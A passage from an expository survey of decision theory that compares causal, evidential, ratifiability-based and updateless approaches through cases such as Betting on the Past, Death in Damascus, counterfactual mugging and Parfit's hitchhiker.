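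The informal argument for skipping the doctor relies on what the agent would do if it met a kitten. If infected agents would refuse with probability 0.2 and healthy ones with probability 0.8, an agent that would refuse is infected with probability 0.2. Skipping is then worth −2, which is better than the −4 for seeing the doctor. On this reading, whether the agent sees the doctor depends on what it would do on a branch it may never reach.

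### Earlier, upstream and known

CDT holds fixed every fact that is not an effect of the act, including the act's causes and facts that are neither causes nor effects of it. The "do" in its formula does not refer to time, so CDT should not be summed up as the view that the past is fixed.

Everitt and colleagues assume that "causality follows time", so in their model an act cannot affect anything earlier. The contract shows why the causal relation matters more than the date. Signing before the prediction helps because the predictor responds to the signature. If the predictor never learned of the contract and could not anticipate its effect, signing early would be as useless as signing late.

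What the agent knows is also separate from what is already settled. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are settled, but the agent doesn't know them. Someone with reliable news from the future would know about events that had not happened yet, some of which might depend on what they did next.

### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed devised a case in which CDT seems to go wrong by holding the past fixed. In McNamara's version, from *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, an agent must choose between two bets on H, a proposition about the state of the world at some time in the distant past. The agent is almost certain that a particular set of deterministic laws is true, and it knows that, given those laws, it takes bet A if H is true and bet B if H is false.

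| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | +$10 | −$1 |

If the laws hold, an agent that takes bet A wins $1 and an agent that takes bet B loses $1, so EDT recommends bet A. But H is about the distant past, so CDT gives it the same probability *p* whichever bet the agent takes. Under CDT, bet A has an expected value of 11*p* − 10 dollars and bet B has an expected value of 11*p* − 1 dollars. CDT therefore values bet B, the losing bet, $9 more than bet A, whatever *p* is.

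The $9 comes from combinations that the laws rule out. The agent will not take bet B if H is true, or bet A if H is false, but CDT includes both combinations in its calculation. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that the case refutes CDT.

Some causalists accept the bet that CDT recommends. McNamara quotes Adam Elga's argument that Betting on the Past has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In both, the agent cannot influence the relevant fact, and one option pays more either way. Anyone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes for this reason has the same reason to take bet B.

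Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, instead change CDT so that it gives no weight to outcomes that the agent knows would require a violation of the laws. The agent ignores the possibility that H is false when evaluating bet A, which leaves +$1, and the possibility that H is true when evaluating bet B, which leaves −$1. The agent therefore takes bet A. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has no comparable reason to exclude any outcome, so it still takes both boxes. This breaks the parallel that Elga relies on, but it requires letting the agent discard particular combinations of act and state, which standard CDT does not allow.

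Other causalists reconsider what would be true if the agent acted differently. On David Lewis's standard account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred. McNamara argues that what we should hold fixed depends on which question matters in the context. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. We naturally say they would have won if they had accepted, because we hold fixed how the coin landed, even though it landed after they declined. McNamara builds a version of CDT on this idea and argues that it gives the right answer in Betting on the Past.

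Holding only the past fixed creates a problem in a companion case, Betting on the Laws. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a scientist who is almost certain that a set of deterministic laws is true, must endorse or deny them in a paper, and wants only to be right. Suppose the laws are true and the scientist endorses them. On Lewis's account, if the scientist had denied them instead, the laws would have been violated, so the denial would have been correct. CDT therefore permits the denial. Williamson and Sandgren suggest including impossible worlds in the comparison, where the laws determine one act and the scientist performs another. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different if someone had acted differently.

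These repairs are elaborate because of a problem that Schwarz describes in *Decision-making under determinism*. An agent cannot influence the past or the laws, so it seems the agent should hold both fixed. But in a deterministic world the past and the laws together entail what the agent will do, so the agent does not act differently in any possible situation where both stay the same. Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that a wide range of theories face a related difficulty. If a theory evaluates acts by supposing that the agent performs them, it cannot favour both endorsing well-supported laws and taking both boxes when the payoffs depend on those laws.

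EDT also has counterintuitive results in some cases of this kind. Schwarz imagines an agent with strong evidence both for the laws and for a description of the early universe, which together entail that it will lower its arm. The agent wants to signal truthfully whether it accepts the two claims together, by lowering its arm for "yes" or raising it for "no". Intuitively, it should lower its arm. But if it raises its arm, the two claims cannot both be true, so "no" is certain to be correct, whereas "yes" is only very probably correct if it lowers its arm. Because EDT conditions on the act, it favours raising the arm and so denying what the evidence supports.

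### News from the future

Betting on the Past concerns an unknown fact about the past. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow examines the reverse case, where an agent knows something about the future because the future event caused that knowledge. He imagines an oracle whose reports are reliable in the same way as an ordinary witness's.

In one of his cases, a girl and her brother each have a Christmas gift, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. The girl has to put a sticker on one of the gifts, which doesn't affect who opens which. The oracle tells her that the gift she puts the sticker on will have the toy. EDT recommends putting the sticker on her own gift, because this would be good news. CDT is indifferent, since the sticker cannot change what is inside.

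The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a causal rule that gives the same answer as EDT here. It applies CDT's two operations in the opposite order. At the start, the toy is equally likely to be in either gift, and the sticker is equally likely to go on either.

- CDT conditions on the oracle's report and then intervenes on the sticker. After the report, the toy is still equally likely to be in either gift, and moving the sticker does not change this. The girl's chance of getting the toy is one half either way.
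- Hitchcock's rule intervenes on the sticker and then conditions on the report. If the sticker is on her gift, the report implies that she has the toy. If it is on her brother's, the report implies that he has it. Her chance is 1 or 0.

The order makes no difference when the agent's evidence is only about things its act cannot affect. It matters here because the act affects the report, even though the girl hears the report first.

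Gallow defends CDT by considering someone who knows more. Suppose the girl would pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, and her brother can see inside both gifts. Whatever he sees, he knows that she would be paying for nothing. An evidentialist can reply that she has to choose without his information. The same test favours the losing bet, B, in Betting on the Past, since someone who knew whether H was true would see that B pays more either way. The test is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks that CDT gets that case wrong.

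Other cases show why CDT cannot hold fixed everything the agent knows, or hold fixed only what happened before the decision. Suppose someone is offered a bet that wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails, and the oracle says that it will land tails. A version of CDT that used the coin's objective chance would value the bet at $25 and recommend it despite the oracle's report. Gallow replies that the bet does not influence the coin, so the agent should hold the result fixed even though it is in the future. The bet is then worth −$50.

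Now suppose the agent chooses which of two coins to toss. The black coin lands heads with probability two-thirds, and tossing it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails with probability two-thirds, and no money depends on it. The oracle says that the coin the agent tosses will land tails. EDT recommends the white coin, because if the agent tosses the black one, it will lose $90. But if the agent tosses the white coin, the oracle's report was about that coin and doesn't show how the black one would have landed, so tossing the black coin would have had an expected value of $30. CDT's advice therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each coin, an instability that arises in other cases too.

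| Fact | Earlier than the act? | Downstream of the act? | Known? | Does CDT hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of Newcomb's box, after the prediction | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Contents of the box, when signing before the prediction | No | Yes | No | No |
| Which gift has the toy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The oracle's report about the sticker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How a coin will land, when only betting on it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
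| How a coin will land, when choosing which to toss | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In a case Gallow calls the Pauper's Problem, a poor man going into battle could spend his life savings on armour, which would raise his chance of surviving from 10 to 90 per cent. An oracle tells him that he will survive. According to EDT, he should keep his money, because surviving with his savings is better news than surviving without them. But if he buys the armour and survives, the armour very probably saved him. Knowing that he will survive does not make his survival inevitable, so he cannot conclude that he would survive without armour.

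The philosopher Reuben Stern proposes holding foreknowledge fixed while supposing different acts. In Stern's example, smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says that the agent's lungs will blacken. Stern thinks the agent may as well smoke. Gallow objects that if smoking is almost the only cause of black lungs, deciding not to smoke gives the agent reason to doubt the oracle. In Gallow's simpler case, someone can take $1 or $100, and an oracle says that they will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If they hold this fixed, taking $1 looks just as good as taking $100.

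### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by whether the agent "wins", meaning that it gets the most utility. They think taking one box wins in Newcomb's problem and petting the kitten wins in the parasite problem, so neither CDT nor EDT is satisfactory. But these verdicts seem to use different comparisons. People who take one box end up richer on average than people who take both. Agents that leave the kitten alone also do better on average than those that pet it (−2 compared with −7), because fewer of them are infected. Petting wins only if we hold each agent's infection fixed and compare what it would get from each act. By the same standard, with the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes wins in Newcomb's problem.

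Sjölander argues that this sort of ambiguity is common, because writers say that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes judging a theory by what would happen if everyone in a population were made to follow it, for example through education. This measure gives a reason to treat the two problems differently, because teaching everyone EDT could change what a predictor put in the boxes but would not change how many people carried a parasite. Sjölander shows that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is what he calls personal decision theory, which tells agents to maximise their own estimate of the utility they themselves would get if an intervention set their act.

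Neal defends CDT by asking how a predictor could work. He argues that a predictor using ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and that people facing it should take both boxes. The participant must have time to deliberate after the predictor has filled the boxes, since any earlier thinking could influence the prediction. Neal thinks a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and their decision might determine what goes in the box. In that case, he argues, CDT also recommends taking one box.

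*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a multi-agent learning framework from Google in which agents choose each action as EDT recommends. Marcus Hutter, who helped develop the sequential theories, is also a co-author of this paper. The agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, and they treat their actions as evidence about others that may work in similar ways, such as AI systems built from the same base model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent of this kind cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

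Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge on behaviour in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The proof requires the true situation to be among the possibilities the agents consider. It defines "optimal" by the evidential rule, so a causalist could accept the theorem and still reject the choices. Neal thinks that under the usual assumptions the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Causalists and evidentialists can agree that one player's choice is good evidence about the other's but does not cause it.

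## Does making up one's mind change which option is best?

CDT and EDT both treat acts already performed as evidence. An agent can also learn from a decision it has not yet carried out. When the concert-goer resolves on Friday to stay in if it rains, they gain evidence about what they will do, even though the resolution closes no branch. They therefore also gain evidence about anything a good predictor of their behaviour has already arranged. In some problems, this evidence makes the chosen option look worse than the one the agent rejected.

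### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death promises to come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death there, because their appointment was always in Aleppo. In the version they analyse, Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if they are in the city the book lists for them. The book's predictions are very reliable, but they were made weeks ago, and nothing the man does now can change them.

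Let escape be worth 10 and death 0, and let *p* be the man's probability that Death waits in Damascus. CDT uses the same *p* to evaluate both cities, because the man's choice has no effect on the book:

- staying in Damascus: 10(1 − *p*)
- going to Aleppo: 10*p*

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) starts the man at *p* = 0.6, which makes staying worth 4 and going worth 6, so he decides to go. But the book is reliable, so his decision is strong evidence that it names Aleppo.

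| The man's state of mind | *p* | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not decided | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Has settled on Aleppo | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Has settled on Damascus | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Evenly balanced | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

Once he settles on either city, the other looks far better. The two are equal only at *p* = 0.5. If the journey has a utility of −1, going is worth 10*p* − 1, and the two cities are equal at *p* = 0.55, where each is worth 4.5. At that point, the man thinks he is slightly more likely to stay than to go.

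If the book is right 99 per cent of the time, he has a 1 per cent chance of surviving in either city, so the value of 5 at the balance point doesn't predict how well he will do. CDT arrives at 5 because it gives weight to the two combinations in which he and Death are in different cities, although he is almost sure that neither will happen. An EDT agent conditions on each act and gets 0.1 for both. The Alignment Forum article *Death in Damascus* points out that such an agent expects to die either way and picks the city where its last day would be more comfortable. If travelling reduces utility by 1, the agent stays where it is.

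Deciding also changes the options' values in Newcomb's problem, but not their ranking. Suppose a CDT agent starts with a probability of one half that the million is in the opaque box, and this probability falls to 0.05 when the agent decides to take both boxes. The value of taking one box drops from $500,000 to $50,000, and the value of taking both drops from $501,000 to $51,000. Taking both is still worth $1,000 more, so the agent has no reason to change its mind. A decision gives the agent a reason to reconsider only when the evidence it provides changes the options' values by different amounts.

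### Options that still look best once chosen

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose system is the classic form of EDT, added a test for such cases to the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes the idea as choosing for the person you expect to be once you have chosen. Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if, supposing the agent had chosen it, no alternative would look better. Under his test, the agent chooses the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility.

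Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes the test exact. Let U(*B* | *A*) be the causal expected utility of *B*, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if it learned that it was going to do *A*. Then *A* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *B*:

U(*A* | *A*) ≥ U(*B* | *A*)

In Newcomb's problem with the 95 per cent predictor, if we suppose that the agent has chosen only the opaque box, taking it has an expected value of $950,000 and taking both boxes has one of $951,000, so choosing one box fails the test. If we suppose instead that the agent has chosen both, taking both is worth $51,000 and taking only the opaque box is worth $50,000, so choosing both passes. Jeffrey had hoped to reach this answer without causal notions, but Skyrms's definition relies on them, because applying it requires first identifying which facts the agent can't influence.

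In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, but other problems have several ratifiable options. In one that Skyrms calls the Nice Demon, a demon predicts which of two options the agent will take. If the prediction is correct, the agent gets 1 for taking the first option or 2 for taking the second, and otherwise gets nothing. Each option looks best once the agent has settled on it, even though the second has twice the reward.

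Skyrms also proves that some agents can be sure in advance that they will choose a ratifiable option. Suppose an agent knows that it will receive some information, condition on it and then take whichever act has the highest expected utility, and knows how it would break any tie. The information might come from an experiment or just from thinking. Such an agent already gives probability zero to every option that is not ratifiable. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option, so he cannot know all of this about himself.

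### Deliberation as repeated revision

The calculations so far have taken the agent from indecision to near-certainty in one step. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms instead has the agent move in small steps. The agent calculates the value of each option, becomes a little more inclined towards those with a higher value than its present mixture of inclinations, updates its other probabilities to match, and calculates again.

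Fusco sets out several rules for the size of the step. One begins with the value of the status quo, which is the average of the options' values weighted by the agent's probability of taking each. Call the amount by which an option exceeds this its excess, or zero if it does not exceed it. The new probability of an act *A* is then:

[*k* × P(*A*) + excess of *A*] / [*k* + sum of all excesses]

The number *k* controls how cautious the agent is. Suppose *k* is 10 and the book never errs, so that *p* equals the man's probability of staying. At 0.6, the status quo is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8, and going to Aleppo is worth 1.2 more. His probability of staying therefore falls to 6/11.2, or about 0.54. It falls to 0.52 and 0.51 in the next two rounds and keeps approaching 0.5. With *k* = 1, he overreacts, and his probability of staying swings from 0.6 to 0.27 and then to 0.83.

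Arntzenius (2007) builds a theory on this process in *No Regrets*. On this theory, a rational agent is one whose probabilities for its own acts are in equilibrium, meaning that its revision rule no longer changes them. If there are finitely many acts and states and the rule is continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium. If there are several, Arntzenius requires the agent to be in one with the highest utility.

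In Death in Damascus, this means that the man ends up assigning a probability of one half to each city. The recommendation is only about what he should believe he will do, not that he should toss a coin. People rarely have a device that can act for them with chances they set, and if they did, each setting would be another option to evaluate. Arntzenius admits that it is odd for a decision theory to evaluate beliefs about acts rather than the acts themselves.

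Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, defends a similar view but treats indecision as a distinctive psychological state. The agent cannot rationally decide on either option, so some chancy process below conscious reasoning selects one. The agent controls whether it is undecided, but has only probabilistic control over what it then does.

### Is it irrational to choose what one will regret?

Arntzenius wants an equilibrium because he holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting their decision, a maxim named after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. The argument for this starts with a friend who shares your initial beliefs and your desires and has since learned more, but may only advise you how to act. You should follow that friend's advice. A later self who differs from you only in having learned more is in the same position as the friend, so if you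 can foresee what that later self will prefer, you should prefer it now.

EDT violates the maxim in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius imagines a participant who types in her choice and then looks inside the boxes before anyone acts on it. Whatever she sees, taking both boxes is then better, and she knew beforehand that it would be. CDT passes this test but fails another, which Arntzenius adapts from the philosopher Andy Egan. In it, Johnny can press a button that kills every psychopath. He values this at 10 if he is not a psychopath and at −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. He thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of being a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he also thinks that if he presses the button, the chance that he is one is 90 per cent. Once he has decided to press it, pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. If he decides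 not to, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10.

Johnny is in equilibrium when his probability of being a psychopath is 1/11 and his probability of pressing is 10/99, or about 10 per cent. Pressing and not pressing are then equally good, so he has nothing to regret. Arntzenius gives slightly lower figures, at which pressing would still be worth 1.

Joyce (2009) distinguishes a strong and a weak principle about regret. The strong one forbids any choice that you know you will regret, while the weak one forbids such a choice only if there is an alternative that you would not regret. In Death in Damascus, the strong principle rules out both cities and the weak one rules out neither. Fusco notes that Joyce favoured ratifiability in 2007 but in 2012 argued against requiring it in problems of this kind. On Joyce's later view, the man should keep deliberating until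 he has taken account of all the evidence his own inclinations provide. The cities will then look equally good, and he may pick either. He will regret his pick, but he would have regretted the other one too, so the regret does not show that he made a mistake.

Joyce has the better argument, because at Arntzenius's equilibrium the man avoids regret only while he remains undecided. He has to be in one city or the other the next day, and as soon as he knows which, *p* moves away from 0.5 and the other city looks better.

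A case from Schwarz shows how avoiding regret can leave someone worse off. Death's predictions are now right only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister is watching and will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. Neither city is ratifiable, because if he settles on Damascus, for example, staying there is worth 4 and going to the other city is worth 6. But if he picks a city and sticks to it, he has a 40 per cent chance of living, whereas if he deliberates until he reaches equilibrium, he ends up unsure and is certain to die.

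Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also sides tentatively with Joyce, arguing that Arntzenius's proposal miscalculates expected utility in many of these cases. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, finds the instability fascinating but harmless if CDT is combined with Skyrms's account of deliberation. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, think that problems like this one are fatal to both CDT and EDT, and propose a different theory.

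### Probabilities from before or after the decision

Before he decides, Johnny values pressing the button at 8.9. Schwarz argues that a reflective agent could not rely on this figure. If pressing were rational and Johnny knew he was rational, he would know he was going to press, and he could then no longer be confident that he was not a psychopath. CDT seems to recommend pressing only if we stipulate Johnny's beliefs and then forbid him to learn from his own reasoning.

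This also answers an objection from Arif Ahmed. Suppose there is a second button that does the same thing for a fee of 1, and that pressing it isn't evidence of being a psychopath. CDT ranks the second button above doing nothing. If the agent must press one of the two buttons, CDT ranks the first above the second, because the first is cheaper whether or not the agent is a psychopath. Ahmed concludes that CDT must also rank the first button above doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the first button has a different value in each comparison. An agent that must press one of the buttons expects to press the first, and so thinks it is probably a psychopath, whereas an agent that can do nothing ends up fairly confident that it is not one.

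Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) describes these problems in general terms. Carrying out some options changes the agent's beliefs or desires, which changes the expected utility of those options. The rule to maximise expected utility is incomplete in these cases because it doesn't specify how to account for that change.

The philosopher William Harper proposed choosing the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility at the last moment of deliberation. Weirich objects that these last-moment probabilities are out of date once the agent has decided. Suppose an agent facing the Nice Demon is 90 per cent confident of taking the first option. The first option then has an expected utility of 0.9 and the second 0.2, so Harper's rule selects the first. But if the agent takes the second option, it will by then be confident of getting 2, and the most it can expect from the first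 is 1.

Weirich also thinks that ratifiability can be a poor guide. In the Shell Game, which Skyrms devised, a reliable predictor sets these payoffs:

| Option | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Only A is ratifiable, and an agent that takes it gets 1. An agent that takes C gets 20 and will wish it had taken B, which would have given it 200. But if it had been the sort of agent that takes B, it would have got 10. Weirich's intuition is that C is the rational choice.

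Under his own rule, the agent first drops any option *A* if, supposing it had chosen *A*, some alternative would look better and no chain of further improvements would lead back to *A*. In Newcomb's problem, this eliminates taking one box, because an agent that switches to both boxes has no reason to switch back. In Death in Damascus, it eliminates nothing, because choosing either city makes the other look better, which leads the agent back to its first choice. The agent then evaluates each remaining option on the supposition that it has chosen that option, and takes the one with the highest value. Weirich's agent thus follows causal reasoning when that reasoning settles on an option, and otherwise compares options much as an EDT agent would.

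Fusco stays closer to CDT but gives less weight to the agent's initial probabilities. Someone in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected them to stay and $15 in Secaucus if she expected them to travel. They start out 75 per cent confident that they will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and travelling $3.75. If they revise their probabilities gradually, they stay in Hoboken, because moving towards Secaucus at first lowers the value of the status quo, from about $6.56 to $6 when the probability of travelling reaches 0.4. The value then rises, reaching $15 when they are certain to travel. Fusco permits the agent to go through this dip, and requires only that they choose, if possible, an act that still looks best as its probability approaches 1.

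Fusco uses this movement of probabilities to answer Elga's argument that CDT cannot both endorse well-supported laws and take both boxes. Elga's proof uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco accepts that the agent may start both with the same probabilities, but argues that the different prizes lead it towards different acts, so its probabilities differ by the time it acts. In a second New Jersey problem, the predictor has put $20 in the person's bank account if she expected them to stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus either way, so travelling is always $5 better. Someone who starts 75 per cent confident of staying can therefore stay in the first problem and travel in the second while following CDT in both.

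The reply assumes that an agent can raise its confidence in any of its options at will. Fusco accepts this and doubts that an agent without this ability would be making a decision.

The table compares these rules in two problems. In the Nice Demon, the agent begins 90 per cent confident of taking the first option. In Death in Damascus, *p* begins at 0.6 and the journey lowers utility by 1.

| Rule | Nice Demon | Death in Damascus |
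|---|---|---|
| CDT with the starting probabilities | First option | Aleppo |
| Harper's rule | First option | No advice, unless the man can randomise |
| Gradual revision | First option | Undecided, with *p* = 0.55 |
| Arntzenius | Second option | Undecided, with *p* = 0.55 |
| Fusco | Either option | No advice, unless the man can randomise |
| Weirich | Second option | Damascus |
| EDT | Second option | Damascus |

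The rules that recommend the first option in the Nice Demon all give weight to what the agent expected of itself before it thought the problem through. That is hard to defend when the agent can expect twice as much by settling on the other option. In Death in Damascus, no choice of probabilities gives the man a city he will be content with afterwards.

### What a decision that can still be revised fixes

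A man who has decided on Damascus can still go to Aleppo. Under CDT, his decision affects how he should rank the cities only through its effect on *p*. Two men with the same *p* should therefore rank the cities the same way, even if one has settled on a city and the other is only guessing where he himself will go.

How far a decision moves *p* depends on how likely the agent is to carry it out. Suppose the book is right 99 per cent of the time, and the man carries out a decision to stay with probability *r* and otherwise goes to Aleppo. Then *p* = 0.01 + 0.98*r*. If he always keeps to his decisions, *p* is 0.99. If he keeps to them 60 per cent of the time, *p* is only about 0.6, and Aleppo looks better by about 6 to 4. If he keeps to them half the time, his decision is no evidence of where Death will be, and neither city looks better.

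The comparison of 9.9 to 0.1 therefore arises only for a man who is practically certain to stay in Damascus, even after noticing that Aleppo looks better. If he might act on the comparison, he cannot be so sure of staying, and the gap narrows. So a man who reopens the question every time cannot keep switching between two firm decisions. He would learn from experience that his decisions were not firm, and *p* would settle near one half.

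On Spohn's strong reading, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the man can reach *p* = 0.99. The new comparison then comes too late to guide him, although he can still see that he would prefer to be on the road to Aleppo. These calculations give no weight to the intention itself, so they don't settle whether merely having formed it could give him a reason to stand by it.

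## Why does updateless decision theory go on counting branches that can no longer be reached?

The man in Damascus revises his probabilities whenever he learns something, even about his own plans. An agent that follows UDT skips this revision when it compares its options, so in counterfactual mugging it still counts heads after seeing tails. It chooses the plan π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, π)

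The sum runs over possible worlds. P(*w*) is the probability the agent gave to world *w* before it observed anything, and U(*w*, π) is the utility of the outcome in that world if the agent follows plan π. The agent uses its observations only after it has found the best plan, to look up what that plan prescribes for its situation.

An updateless agent can still learn from experience. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The forecast it makes after one red ball affects its score only in the sequences that begin with red, and in four-ninths of those the second ball is also red. The best plan is therefore to forecast 4/9 after a red ball, as conditioning would. The sequences that begin with white still count, but they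 add the same amount to the expected score whatever the agent forecasts after a red ball, so they don't affect which forecast is best.

### What depends on the agent's answer

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, written before the theory was called UDT, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program that takes all of the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns a decision as output. A possible world is a larger program that may run this algorithm in several places. To choose its output for a given input, the algorithm works out how each world would unfold for each output it could return.

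In counterfactual mugging, updateless decision theory keeps counting the heads world because that world contains Omega's prediction of what the algorithm returns when the input is "tails". Dai's agent can ignore a world only if that world never runs the algorithm on the present input and does not depend on the output in any other way. On this account, a branch matters when what happens on it depends on the agent's answer, even if the agent can no longer reach it.

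Dai leaves open how an agent should estimate these dependencies. He assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities, and uses expected utility as a placeholder for whatever turns out to be the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

### From single outputs to whole plans

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) compares Dai's first version, now called UDT1, with UDT1.1, the revision Dai published in 2010. A UDT1 agent receives an input and picks the best output for that input, without first choosing a plan. A UDT1.1 agent first finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, which is a plan in the sense used here, and then returns the output that the mapping assigns to the input it received.

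The difference shows up when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1, following UDT1, asks what copy 2 would do if copy 1 chose A. Whether it supposes that copy 2 would choose the same letter or the other one, A and B are worth the same (nothing in the first case, $10 in the second), so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and choose A too, and then neither gets anything.

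Under UDT1.1, each copy compares four plans: both choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are equally good. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way and each carries out its own part. This repair depends on the copies being identical. Two agents with different programs might list the plans in different orders and break the tie differently. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has a choice to make after only one of the possible observations, so both versions of UDT pay.

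### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who can tell what the traveller would do offers a lift to town, but only to someone who would pay on arrival. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* gives being left in the desert a utility of 0 and being rescued a utility of 10, with 1 subtracted for paying. If the driver never errs, a plan to pay is worth 9 and a plan to refuse is worth 0. Once the traveller is in town, the branch where the driver leaves them behind can no longer be reached, so the choice is between 9 for paying and 10 for refusing. If the driver is right with probability *r*, a plan to pay is worth 9*r* and a plan to refuse is worth 10(1 − *r*), so planning to pay is better when *r* is above about 0.53.

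In another variation of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million there, would take only that box. MacDermott and colleagues explain why the prediction has to be about the agent's response to that particular observation. If the predictor had to forecast whether the agent would take one box, an agent could always prove it wrong by taking one box if the million was missing and both if it was there.

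An agent that follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes, since it can see what is in them. MacDermott and colleagues calculate its expected winnings when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The agent usually finds the second box empty, so it expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If it could commit beforehand to taking only the second box when it sees the million, it would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Precommitting is therefore worth $979,010 to it. A UDT agent expects $990,010 without precommitting.

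| Problem | UDT's plan, in advance | The alternative, in advance | UDT's act, at the node | The alternative, at the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | +$4,950 | $0 | −$100 | $0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Transparent boxes, after seeing the million | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Counterfactual mugging is the hardest of these cases for UDT. The hitchhiker who pays is alive in town, and the agent that leaves the $1,000 behind goes home with a million. Being willing to give something up has very probably helped them on the branch they are on. When Omega's coin lands tails, the agent that pays $100 gets nothing for it, and it would have seen tails just as often if it were the sort of agent that refuses.

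### The case for paying

One argument for paying is that the agent would have committed to paying if it had heard about the game before the toss. But "do what you would have committed to" fails as a general principle. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett describes a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the person considering it. Anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. Preregistering and then joining would have been the best plan, with a gain of $50, but this person can't remember whether they preregistered. If they think they did with probability *p*, joining is worth 100*p* − 50 dollars, so they should join only if *p* is at least one half. Someone who knows they forgot to preregister would be foolish to join on the grounds that they should have preregistered.

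The discount depends on an earlier act, whereas Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do when asked. An agent that pays without ever having committed to it has the same prospects before the toss as one that signed a contract. The gym case therefore doesn't refute UDT, but it does show that the justification for paying has to come from how Omega responds to the agent's disposition, not from the imagined commitment.

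Some philosophers excuse a decision theory that does badly only because the agent had no chance to bind itself. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used this excuse to defend standard decision theory in cases where it leads such agents to disaster through a series of choices. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that the excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. Without the excuse, the $979,010 counts against CDT and EDT. But this objection concerns how agents who follow those theories fare on average, and it doesn't settle what an agent should do after seeing tails.

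A second argument concerns agents that can change how they decide. If a CDT agent expected to meet Omega next week and could rewrite its decision procedure today, it would make itself pay. LessWrong's entry on UDT presents this as a practical concern for AI, because a system that can foresee such conflicts has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests an algorithm that returns whatever its creator would have entered for the present input in a giant table of answers. A creator filling in the table before the toss would enter "pay".

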